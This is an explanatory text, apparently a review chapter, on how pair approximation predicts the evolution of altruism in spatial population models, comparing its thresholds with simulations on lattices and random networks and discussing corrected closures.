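Both derivations use pair approximation, but the approximation loses more information in the lattice model. When an altruist's offspring settles in an empty site, the approximation leaves out the altruists already living around that site, which makes the value 1/z too low. In the death–birth calculation, no site stays empty, so the equations can distinguish the surroundings of a dead altruist from those of a dead selfish player.

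Lion (2009), in *Relatedness in spatially structured populations with empty sites*, isolates the missing term. Without selection or migration,

D = 1/z + φD_0,

where D_0 = q_{A|0A} − q_{A|0S} is the assortment between individuals on opposite sides of an empty site. Pair approximation sets D_0 to zero. If the habitat is almost full, however, D approaches 1/(z − 1) on a network without loops, and D_0 must then be 1/(z − 1)². With four neighbours, this is 1/9, and 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 is 1/3, as required.

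The lattice model becomes death–birth replacement as the habitat fills. If individuals reproduce very often, a neighbour's offspring fills each vacated site almost at once, and the neighbours with the highest birth rates are the most likely to fill it. Lion points out that models with a fixed population density tacitly assume such rapid reproduction. In a nearly full habitat, the entire gap between 4 and 5.33 is therefore an error of the closure. With more empty sites, part of the gap is real, since the assortment in simulations falls below 1/(z − 1), though not as far as 1/z.

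### Offspring that displace their neighbours

Lion and Gandon also built a model with both kinds of competition, in which an offspring can settle in an empty site or displace a neighbour. The strength of displacement, here called θ, measures how readily an offspring takes an occupied site compared with an empty one. At θ = 0 this is the lattice model, and at θ = 1 offspring take both kinds of site equally easily.

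Parasitoid insects, whose larvae develop inside other insects, suggest an intermediate case. Some females lay eggs in hosts that already contain another female's larva. In species where only one larva per host survives, the second usually dies, so θ would be above zero but well below 1.

Altruists now grow at a rate per head of

b_A q_{0|A} − d + θ q_{S|A}(b_AS − b_SA),

where b_AS is the rate at which altruists' offspring displace selfish neighbours and b_SA is the rate of the reverse. Displacement leaves the number of individuals unchanged, so the empty share of a player's neighbours is still h = d/b_0.

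Lion and Gandon consider two forms of displacement, based on the death–birth and birth–death update rules for graphs.

For rare altruists under weak selection, the growth rate is approximately a weighted sum of two advantages. Their advantage in filling empty sites, BφD − C, has weight (1 − T)h. Their advantage in displacing selfish neighbours has weight (1 − hT)θq_{S|A}. Here T = (1/z)/(1 + h + φθq_{S|A}). As the habitat fills, h goes to zero and only the displacement term remains.

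Under death–birth displacement the two advantages are equal, so the weights make no difference and the condition remains BφD > C. Under birth–death displacement, the second advantage is only BφD − C − B/z. The additional loss of B/z arises because the altruist's rival is also its neighbour and receives its help. Altruists can then invade if

BφD > C + ψB/z,

where ψ is the weight of displacement divided by the sum of both weights. It rises from 0 without displacement to 1 in a full habitat with displacement.

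The assortment follows from counting AA pairs. They form when an altruist's offspring enters an empty site or displaces a selfish neighbour, and they end when either altruist dies or a selfish neighbour's offspring displaces it. Setting gains equal to losses gives

D = (1/z)(h + θq_{S|A})/(h + φθq_{S|A}).

This is 1/z without displacement and 1/(z − 1) in a full habitat with displacement. In the full habitat, BφD equals B/z, so the death–birth condition becomes B/C > z. In the birth–death condition, B/z appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 0 > C, so altruists fail at any B/C, just as on the full graph.

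For four neighbours and θ = 1, these formulas give the following values.

| Empty share of neighbours, h | Assortment, D | B/C needed, death–birth | B/C needed, birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 4.00 | no ratio is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 4.20 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 4.57 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 4.91 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 5.7 |

Empty sites slightly hurt altruists under death–birth displacement because they lower assortment. Assortment falls just as much under birth–death displacement, but altruists also have fewer selfish neighbours, so they less often compete with a rival they have helped. At h = 0.75, where pair approximation predicts extinction, an average altruist's only neighbour is another altruist. Displacement then no longer matters, and both ratios reach the lattice threshold of 5.33.

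Lion and Gandon simulated invasions with about 10, 40 and 60 per cent of neighbouring sites empty, and the results followed both trends. The death–birth result contradicts the common expectation that empty sites favour altruism by giving extra offspring somewhere to go. However, if altruists lose fitness only when they have neighbours to help, empty sites favour them under both forms of displacement.

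### Local and global competition

Despite the names "death–birth" and "birth–death", the order of the two events does not decide the outcome. Grafen and Archetti (2008) showed this in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* by changing which event depends on payoffs.

Altruists can succeed when payoffs affect competition between neighbours, but not when they affect only competition across the whole population. Suppose a random individual reproduces first, and its neighbours with low payoffs are then the most likely to die and make room for the offspring. Altruism then evolves under the same condition as with ordinary death–birth updating, even though the birth comes first. If payoffs instead determine who dies in the whole population, and a random neighbour then fills the site, altruism fails as it does under birth–death updating.

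If payoffs affect both events, altruists can still succeed but need about twice the usual benefit-to-cost ratio. This agrees with the earlier payoff comparisons. Adding an altruist's average advantage in the contest for a vacated site, b − zc, to its disadvantage against a neighbour, −zc, gives b − 2zc, which is positive if b/c > 2z.

The same distinction matters when whole groups compete. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated groups of about 100 individuals arranged in a ring. Cooperators were at a disadvantage within their group, and each group also played a Prisoner's Dilemma against its two neighbours. The payoffs influenced which groups split in two and which died out. Cooperation could persist if selection within groups was not too strong, and it reached higher levels when the payoffs affected competition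 between neighbouring groups than when they affected competition across the whole ring.

### Is death–birth replacement realistic?

Lion and Gandon doubt that death–birth displacement corresponds to a realistic life cycle. They compare their model to the spread of a disease, with sites as hosts, births as transmission and deaths as recovery. Displacement is then superinfection, in which a new strain takes over an already infected host. Birth–death displacement fits this comparison, because a strain that transmits more often takes over more hosts. Death–birth displacement would require an infection to end for unrelated reasons and a strain from a neighbouring host to replace it immediately.

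They also see little use for the rule. It gives nearly the same condition as competition for empty sites, so its main effect is to let altruism evolve in a full habitat.

This criticism is convincing for displacement but less so for populations that are full because they reproduce quickly. In a dense forest, for example, when a tree dies, the seedlings of nearby trees compete for the gap. No seedling has to displace a living tree, so death–birth updating is a reasonable simplification as long as gaps close quickly.

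The rule can also be defended as a model of imitation among people. Ohtsuki and colleagues allow reproduction to be cultural, so that others copy the strategy of someone who does well, and Wang and colleagues describe updating as learning from neighbours. A person who drops one strategy adopts another at once, so it is natural for the model to have no empty sites.

However, death–birth updating also assumes that people ignore how well their own strategy has worked. This may suit newcomers who take over someone's place in a network, because they have no results of their own yet. People who also consider their own payoff follow the imitation rule, which has a threshold of z + 2. If they compare themselves with only one neighbour at a time, altruism fails at any ratio. Choosing between the rules therefore requires evidence about how people learn, and the Spanish experiment suggests that payoffs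 may not guide them at all.

### Which condition to use

For real organisms, a good first step is to observe what happens to a site after its occupant dies. If the site stays empty for much of a typical lifetime, the lattice condition is the better choice. If neighbours' offspring fill it almost immediately, the death–birth rule is more accurate. If newcomers regularly displace living neighbours, the result depends on whether altruism affects the local contest for a site or the number of attempts to take one.

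| Situation | B/C must exceed | With four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring need an empty site, and many sites are empty | z²/(z − 1), or somewhat less | 5.33 |
| Neighbours' offspring fill each vacated site at once | z | 4 |
| People copy a neighbour and ignore their own payoff | z | 4 |
| People copy a neighbour or keep their own strategy, depending on payoffs | z + 2 | 6 |
| Payoffs affect both who dies and who fills the site | about 2z | 8 |
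| Offspring displace random neighbours, and half of the neighbouring sites are empty | depends on h and θ | 8.3 if θ = 1 |
| Offspring displace random neighbours, and every site is full | no ratio is enough | none |
| People compare themselves with one neighbour at a time | no ratio is enough | none |

The table applies to large populations without migration in which every site has the same number of neighbours, altruism has only a small effect on births or on the chance of being copied, and altruists always bear the full cost. If altruism affects survival, or if the cost depends on whether neighbouring sites are occupied, the ratios for those cases apply instead.

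## Checking the prediction: simulations, signs of failure and better approximations

Without migration, pair approximation predicts that altruists can invade only if B/C > 5.33 on any network with four neighbours per site, whether it is a square lattice or a random regular network. This is because the closed equations describe the network only by its number of neighbours. Simulations of the full model show that the true threshold can be lower even on a random network, and that the approximation is less accurate on lattices. In models that form large patterns, it can predict the wrong kind of outcome.

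### A test by simulation

The procedure below is based on the one Lion and Gandon used for their model of competition for empty sites and adds two checks (steps 1 and 5).

1. Simulate selfish players alone until their density stops drifting. The empty share of their neighbours should equal d/b_0, which holds without the closure, so a mismatch points to a programming error. A mismatch in the density p_S measures the error of the closure.
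2. Replace one random selfish player with a neutral mutant and follow its descendants until they die out or take over. Repeat this many times. The share of takeovers is the baseline.
3. Do the same with a mutant that is slightly altruistic.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the altruist's fixation probability. Altruism is favoured if the whole interval lies above the baseline and disfavoured if it lies below.
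5. On a large network with many scattered altruists, let their clusters form and then measure the triplets that the closure replaces.

Steps 2 and 3 need many runs. In the running example, with 900 sites, a million runs estimate the baseline to within about 4 per cent. Ten thousand runs would produce only about 28 takeovers, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 10.

According to Lion and Gandon's formula for weak selection, a million runs can locate the critical C/B to within about 0.0025 for a mutant with B = 0.1 in the running example. Ten thousand runs can locate it only to within about 0.025, which is too coarse to detect many of the errors described below.

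A 95 per cent confidence interval must also extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The formula printed with Lion and Gandon's results extends only one, which gives a confidence level of about 68 per cent. If they used the formula as printed, their results closest to the threshold are less certain than they appear.

For step 5, the first triplet to measure is q_{A|A0}, which determines how much help a breeding altruist receives. Pair approximation replaces it with q_{A|A}. In the earlier example of two adjacent altruists, q_{A|A} is 1/4. Together, the two altruists have three empty neighbours. The altruist next to each empty site has one altruist among its other three neighbours, so q_{A|A0} is 1/3.

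A single cluster says little about the closure, but the same count over thousands of clusters is a direct test of it. An exact relation helps to interpret the result:

q_{A|A0} = q_{A|A} × q_{0|AA}/q_{0|A}.

The closure is therefore accurate if an altruist with an altruistic neighbour has the same fraction of empty sites among its other neighbours as the average altruist has among all its neighbours. In the example, the fraction is higher, 1/2 instead of 3/8.

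The second triplet to measure is q_{A|0A}, the share of altruists among the other neighbours of an empty site that is next to an altruist. Pair approximation sets it to zero when altruists are rare, which causes most of the error on random networks.

### Random networks: assortment rises as the habitat fills

Lion and Gandon measured assortment in simulations of neutral types on a random regular network of 10,000 sites with four neighbours each and no migration. Pair approximation predicts assortment of 1/4 however full the habitat is. The simulated assortment was always higher and rose towards 1/3 as the sites filled up.

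A triplet approximation treats the densities of triplets as unknowns and closes the equations one level higher than pair approximation does. It matched the simulated assortment closely and gave the correct limit of 1/3 for a full habitat.

The critical C/B is φ times the assortment, so it rises from 0.1875 to 0.25 as the assortment rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The benefit-to-cost ratio that altruists need to invade therefore falls from 5.33 to 4.

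To test this threshold, Lion and Gandon introduced single altruists with B = 0.1 and C between 0.005 and 0.03 into selfish populations on 900 sites. Empty sites made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of a player's neighbourhood, and they ran a million trials for each combination. The condition BφD > C, where D is the assortment from the triplet approximation, correctly predicted which altruists did better than neutral mutants and which did worse. The difference in fixation probability also had the predicted size when selection was weak.

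The test thus supported the form of the condition from pair approximation, but not the value 1/z for the assortment. Using this value can give the wrong direction of selection. In an almost full habitat, pair approximation predicts that altruists with C/B = 0.22 will decline, but they spread. Lion and Gandon conclude that pair approximation may be insufficient to predict the direction of selection even on a random regular network.

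The direction of the error is known. With four neighbours and no migration, the assortment on such a network lies between 1/4 and 1/3, so altruists should invade if B/C is above 5.33 and fail if it is below 4. Only ratios in between require a better estimate. These tests do not cover migration, for which Lion and Gandon had to rely on pair approximation alone.

Lion and van Baalen (2009) found a similar bias in *The evolution of juvenile-adult interactions in populations structured in age and space*, which models adults that can either protect or eat the young next to them. Costly care for the young never evolves in a well-mixed population. It did evolve in simulations with local interaction, but ordinary pair approximation had a substantial quantitative bias, even on random networks. This contradicted the usual expectation that ordinary pair approximation suits random networks and needs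 correction only on lattices.

### Why lattices are harder

The closure ignores loops. On a large random regular network these are usually long, but on a lattice they are short.

| Network | Neighbours per site | Shortest loop | Share of pairs of a site's neighbours that are adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large random regular | 4 | usually long | almost 0 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 4 steps | 0 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 3 steps | 2/5 |
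| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 3 steps | 3/7 |

The last column is the clustering coefficient. On a triangular lattice, any two adjacent sites have two neighbours in common. An altruist next to a given site may therefore have offspring on other neighbours of that site, but the closure treats those neighbours as independent.

Loops raise the assortment, but this does not necessarily help altruists. In a full habitat, random walks trace the ancestry of two neighbours. On a random regular network, these walks may never meet, which keeps the assortment at about 1/3. On an infinite square lattice, they always meet eventually, so the assortment keeps rising slowly towards 1.

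With an assortment of 1, the condition BφD > C would require a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.33, but the exact threshold for death–birth replacement on a large square lattice is still 4. The loops in the lattice that surround an altruist with relatives also make those relatives compete with it for nearby sites. Lion and Gandon's condition omits the effect of altruism on empty sites two steps away, which can be large on a lattice. Measuring the assortment therefore cannot replace comparing fixation probabilities.

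Simulations confirm that networks with the same number of neighbours per site can behave differently. In Lion and van Baalen's model, caring adults displaced non-caring ones on both a triangular lattice and a random network with six neighbours per site, but much more slowly on the lattice. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* compares a square lattice with random regular graphs, both with four neighbours per site, and reports more cooperators on the lattice in the long run in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Loops can thus slow an invasion in one model and raise the final level of cooperation in another, while ordinary pair approximation predicts no difference between the networks in either model.

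*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, November 2026) makes the same comparison for a model in which each link between two players is either rich or depleted. Cooperation tends to make a link rich, but players get a higher payoff from defecting on rich links and from cooperating on depleted ones. Players imitate their neighbours, and there are no empty sites.

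Betz and colleagues simulated 10,000 players with four neighbours each, starting with between 1 and 90 per cent cooperators. In a well-mixed population with the same parameters, the starting share of cooperators determines whether everyone ends up cooperating or defecting. Pair approximation correctly predicted that with four neighbours the population moves towards an intermediate level of cooperation instead. The simulated population changed more slowly than predicted on a random network, and the agreement was weaker still on a square lattice. But with other parameters the approximation was close to the simulations on both networks, so the lattice's short loops do not always cause a large error.

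### From a line to a square lattice

A line of sites has no short loops, so it should suit pair approximation well. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997) tested this in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* with players who either always defect or play tit-for-tat. Neighbours play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a higher total score lowers a player's death rate. When a player dies, a copy of a random neighbour immediately takes its place.

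Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability. Pair approximation predicts that tit-for-tat takes over if this probability is above 0.6, no matter how few players use the strategy at first, and disappears if the probability is lower.

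On a line, the result depends only on the players at the boundaries between clusters, which makes the prediction easy to check. At a probability of 0.6, neighbours play 2.5 rounds on average:

- A tit-for-tat player at the boundary earns 7.5 points from its tit-for-tat neighbour and 1.5 from the defector on its other side, a total of 9.
- A defector at the boundary earns 6.5 points from its tit-for-tat neighbour and 2.5 from the other defector, also a total of 9.

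If more rounds follow on average, tit-for-tat players at the boundary live longer than the defectors next to them, and their clusters tend to expand. Simulations on a ring of 500 sites agreed with the threshold of 0.6. An approximation that ignored neighbours gave a threshold of 0.78 for tit-for-tat to persist against defectors, and wrongly predicted that above this value the winner would depend on the starting shares.

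On a square lattice with eight neighbours per site, pair approximation predicts that tit-for-tat can invade when rare if the probability of another round is above 0.77, but in simulations about 0.7 was enough. Between 0.49 and 0.77, the approximation predicts that whichever type is common enough at the start wins, and simulations on 100 by 100 sites agreed. At a probability of 0.6, tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs if it started with 70 per cent of the sites, but defectors won if it started with half or fewer.

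On an infinite lattice, however, the winner cannot depend on the starting shares. Chance would create large areas of each type somewhere, and the type whose areas expand at the boundaries would win. Pair approximation fails here because it does not represent such areas, as Nakamaru and colleagues point out. A simulation on a moderately large lattice can therefore agree with the approximation and still be misleading about a much larger population. Repeating the simulation on lattices of different sizes guards against this.

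### The shape of an invading cluster

Near the threshold, altruists may need more than a small cluster to invade. In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) placed square blocks of cooperators among defectors on a fully occupied lattice where each site had eight neighbours. In each step, a random player compared its payoff with that of a random neighbour and could copy the neighbour only if the neighbour had a higher payoff.

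Under weak selection, cooperation fails at any benefit-to-cost ratio if players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. Selection here was strong, and cooperators could spread if the cost was less than about 15 per cent of the benefit, which is a ratio above 6.7. Their success took different forms:

- At costs below 6 per cent of the benefit, cooperators expanded as one connected cluster with strips of defectors inside it.
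- At higher costs, they broke up into many separate, compact clusters.
- At a cost of 14 per cent, close to the limit, a cluster needed about 60 cooperators to survive.

Pair approximation predicts that cooperators can survive at higher costs than they did in the simulations. It also does not capture how much the first cluster matters. In the pair equations, the initial clustering among cooperators drops sharply and hardly affects the result, but in the simulations a 15 by 15 block of cooperators could succeed where a 3 by 3 block usually died out.

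After a short period in which the cluster and its surroundings adjusted to each other, the number of cooperators grew with the square of time, because the cluster's edge advanced at a steady speed in two dimensions. An invasion exponent λ describes exponential growth, so on a lattice it can describe many small clusters scattered over a large area, but not a single large one. While λ applies, a plot of the logarithm of the number of altruists against time is roughly a straight line. The plot flattens when growth takes place only at the edges of large clusters.

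Fu and colleagues traced the poor predictions to loops, which matter most in compact clusters. For comparison, they simulated the snowdrift game, in which a player does better by cooperating if the partner defects. There, cooperators form thin branches instead of compact clusters, and pair approximation predicted the shape of the clusters well over most of the range.

Pair approximation still failed at high costs. It predicts that cooperators survive at any v below 1, where v is a measure of the cost that runs from 0 to 1, but in simulations they disappeared at about v = 7/9, or 0.78. Above this value, a lone cooperator among eight defectors earns less than each of them does, because it earns 8(1 − v) and each defector earns 1 + v.

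### Failures of kind

Pair approximation can still be useful when its predictions are slightly too high or too low. Predicting the wrong kind of outcome is a more serious error, and most such errors involve patterns much larger than a pair of sites.

In a 2000 chapter on pair approximations for different spatial geometries, Van Baalen warns about spirals and similar large patterns, where what happens at a site depends on whether it lies at the front, middle or back of a wave. Pair densities average over all these positions. Tainaka's 1994 work on rock–paper–scissors provides an example. Each of the three types displaces one of the others and is displaced by the third, so patches of the three types move across the lattice. The pair equations do not contain these patches, so they do not reproduce their effect on the population.

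In Stacey's host–consumer model, pair approximation can wrongly predict whether a mutant invades. Consumers spread between neighbouring hosts, much like a disease, and a mutant consumer may differ in transmissibility, meaning how readily it spreads to the next host. Pair approximation almost always predicts that the more transmissible type invades. On the lattice, however, a highly transmissible type can spread at first, then use up the hosts around it and die out with them.

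A consumer that spreads slowly is altruistic because it reproduces less and leaves hosts for its neighbours. Pair approximation would not capture the advantage of this restraint. Highly transmissible consumers do damage that appears only over many generations and across whole patches of hosts, so a simulation that stops after the mutant's first increase would not show it either.

Such failures can also have causes other than large patterns. On a random network with ten neighbours per player, Betz and colleagues found that pair approximation predicted lasting oscillations in the share of cooperators, whereas the average of ten simulations showed oscillations that died away. Averaging may cause part of this damping, because oscillations cancel out when runs drift out of step. The approximation predicted the first few cycles well.

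Pair approximation is also less accurate near the threshold for survival. Ellner (2001), in *Pair Approximation for Lattice Models with Multiple Interaction Scales*, studied a single species in which crowding raises the death rate. The approximation matched simulations almost exactly at high birth rates, but overestimated the density when the birth rate was closer to the minimum for survival.

In one of Ellner's examples, the birth rate is 3, and the death rate rises from 1 for an isolated individual to 6 for one with eight occupied neighbours. A well-mixed population would fill 25 per cent of the sites. Solving the pair equations gives 21 per cent, and the simulated density was 17 per cent. Pair approximation thus corrects only about half of the error from ignoring space. A similar gap in step 1 of the test would be a reason to distrust the invasion threshold before adding any altruists.

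### Corrected closures

One remedy is to replace q_{a|bc} ≈ q_{a|b} with a formula that allows for loops. Sato, Matsuda and Sasaki introduced an improved pair approximation in 1994, in a study of pathogens that can drive their hosts to extinction on a lattice. Fu and colleagues give a later version by van Baalen, which uses the clustering coefficient, here called χ. For a full lattice with altruists and selfish players, it is

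q_{A|AS} = q_{A|A}[1 − χ + χ p_AS/(p_A p_S)].

The fraction at the end is the density of neighbouring altruist–selfish pairs divided by the density expected from random mixing. It is below 1 if altruists cluster.

Suppose altruists occupy a tenth of the sites on a square lattice with eight neighbours per site, and 60 per cent of an altruist's neighbours are altruists. Then p_AS = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the fraction is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.44. With χ = 3/7, the formula gives q_{A|AS} = 0.46 instead of 0.6. An altruist with a selfish neighbour is probably at the edge of a cluster, and so has fewer altruists among its other neighbours.

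Closures of this kind predicted the general trends in Fu and colleagues' simulations only slightly better than the ordinary closure did. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corrected approximation erred in the opposite direction, predicting that cooperators die out at costs at which they actually survive.

This correction also makes no difference for a square lattice with four neighbours. No two neighbours of a site are adjacent there, so χ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary closure. The lattice still has loops of four steps, so a correction for it has to account for them in some other way.

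Lion and van Baalen proposed another correction to the ordinary closure, which made their predictions quantitatively accurate. They still considered the ordinary version useful because its bias led them to notice correlations beyond pairs, which influence how care for the young evolves.

Ellner's extension relaxes ordinary pair approximation's assumption that births, help and competition all take place among the same neighbours. It divides the sites around an individual into near and far ones and uses separate pair equations for each group, so offspring can travel farther than the effects of crowding, or less far. The method still applies the ordinary closure within each group, so it does not correct for loops.

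The range of each interaction affects the density. In the example with a well-mixed density of 25 per cent, Ellner simulated offspring that settled over a wide area while individuals competed only with their eight nearest neighbours, and the density rose to 27 per cent. With the ranges reversed, it fell to 19 per cent. The multiscale equations correctly predicted the direction of both changes. This suggests that models of altruism should treat how far offspring travel separately from how far help reaches, as when bacteria's secretions spread farther than their daughter cells.

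### Triplets or simulation

Closing the equations at triplets worked well on random networks, but it makes the algebra much longer. With three states per site, there are six kinds of pair and 18 kinds of triplet. On a square lattice, straight and bent triplets also need separate equations. Lion and van Baalen call the resulting systems unwieldy. Lion and Gandon reduced the algebra by using the triplet approximation only to calculate the assortment of neutral types, then inserting the result into the simpler condition from pair approximation.

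Ellner recommends simulation for accurate numbers. He regards approximations as a way to understand the main properties of a model and to choose which parameter values to simulate. He also warns against using pair approximation to predict how fast a species spreads when a few of its offspring travel long distances, because the speed depends on those few.

Lion warns that when using simulations, it is easy to get lost in unnecessary details and to explain the results with an attractive but untested story. For instance, a simulation may show that altruists spread at B/C = 5 and fail at 4.5 without showing whether the difference is due to the help they receive or the empty sites around them, two effects that equations can separate.

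### Closing the equations as late as possible

Lion recommends treating closure as a last resort. In his view, it is necessary for accurate numbers but often not for qualitative conclusions.

In the altruism model, for example, the exact relation D = 1/z + φD_0 shows that pair approximation leaves out D_0, the assortment across an empty site. One can then estimate D_0 from a triplet approximation or a simulation of neutral types.

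Delaying the closure also reduces the number of simulations needed. On a random regular network, one set of neutral runs gives the assortment for a given birth rate and death rate, and BφD > C then gives the critical ratio for every small benefit and cost. A few runs with altruists near that ratio are enough to check it. On a square or triangular lattice, the condition itself may be inaccurate, so the altruists have to be simulated over the whole range of costs.
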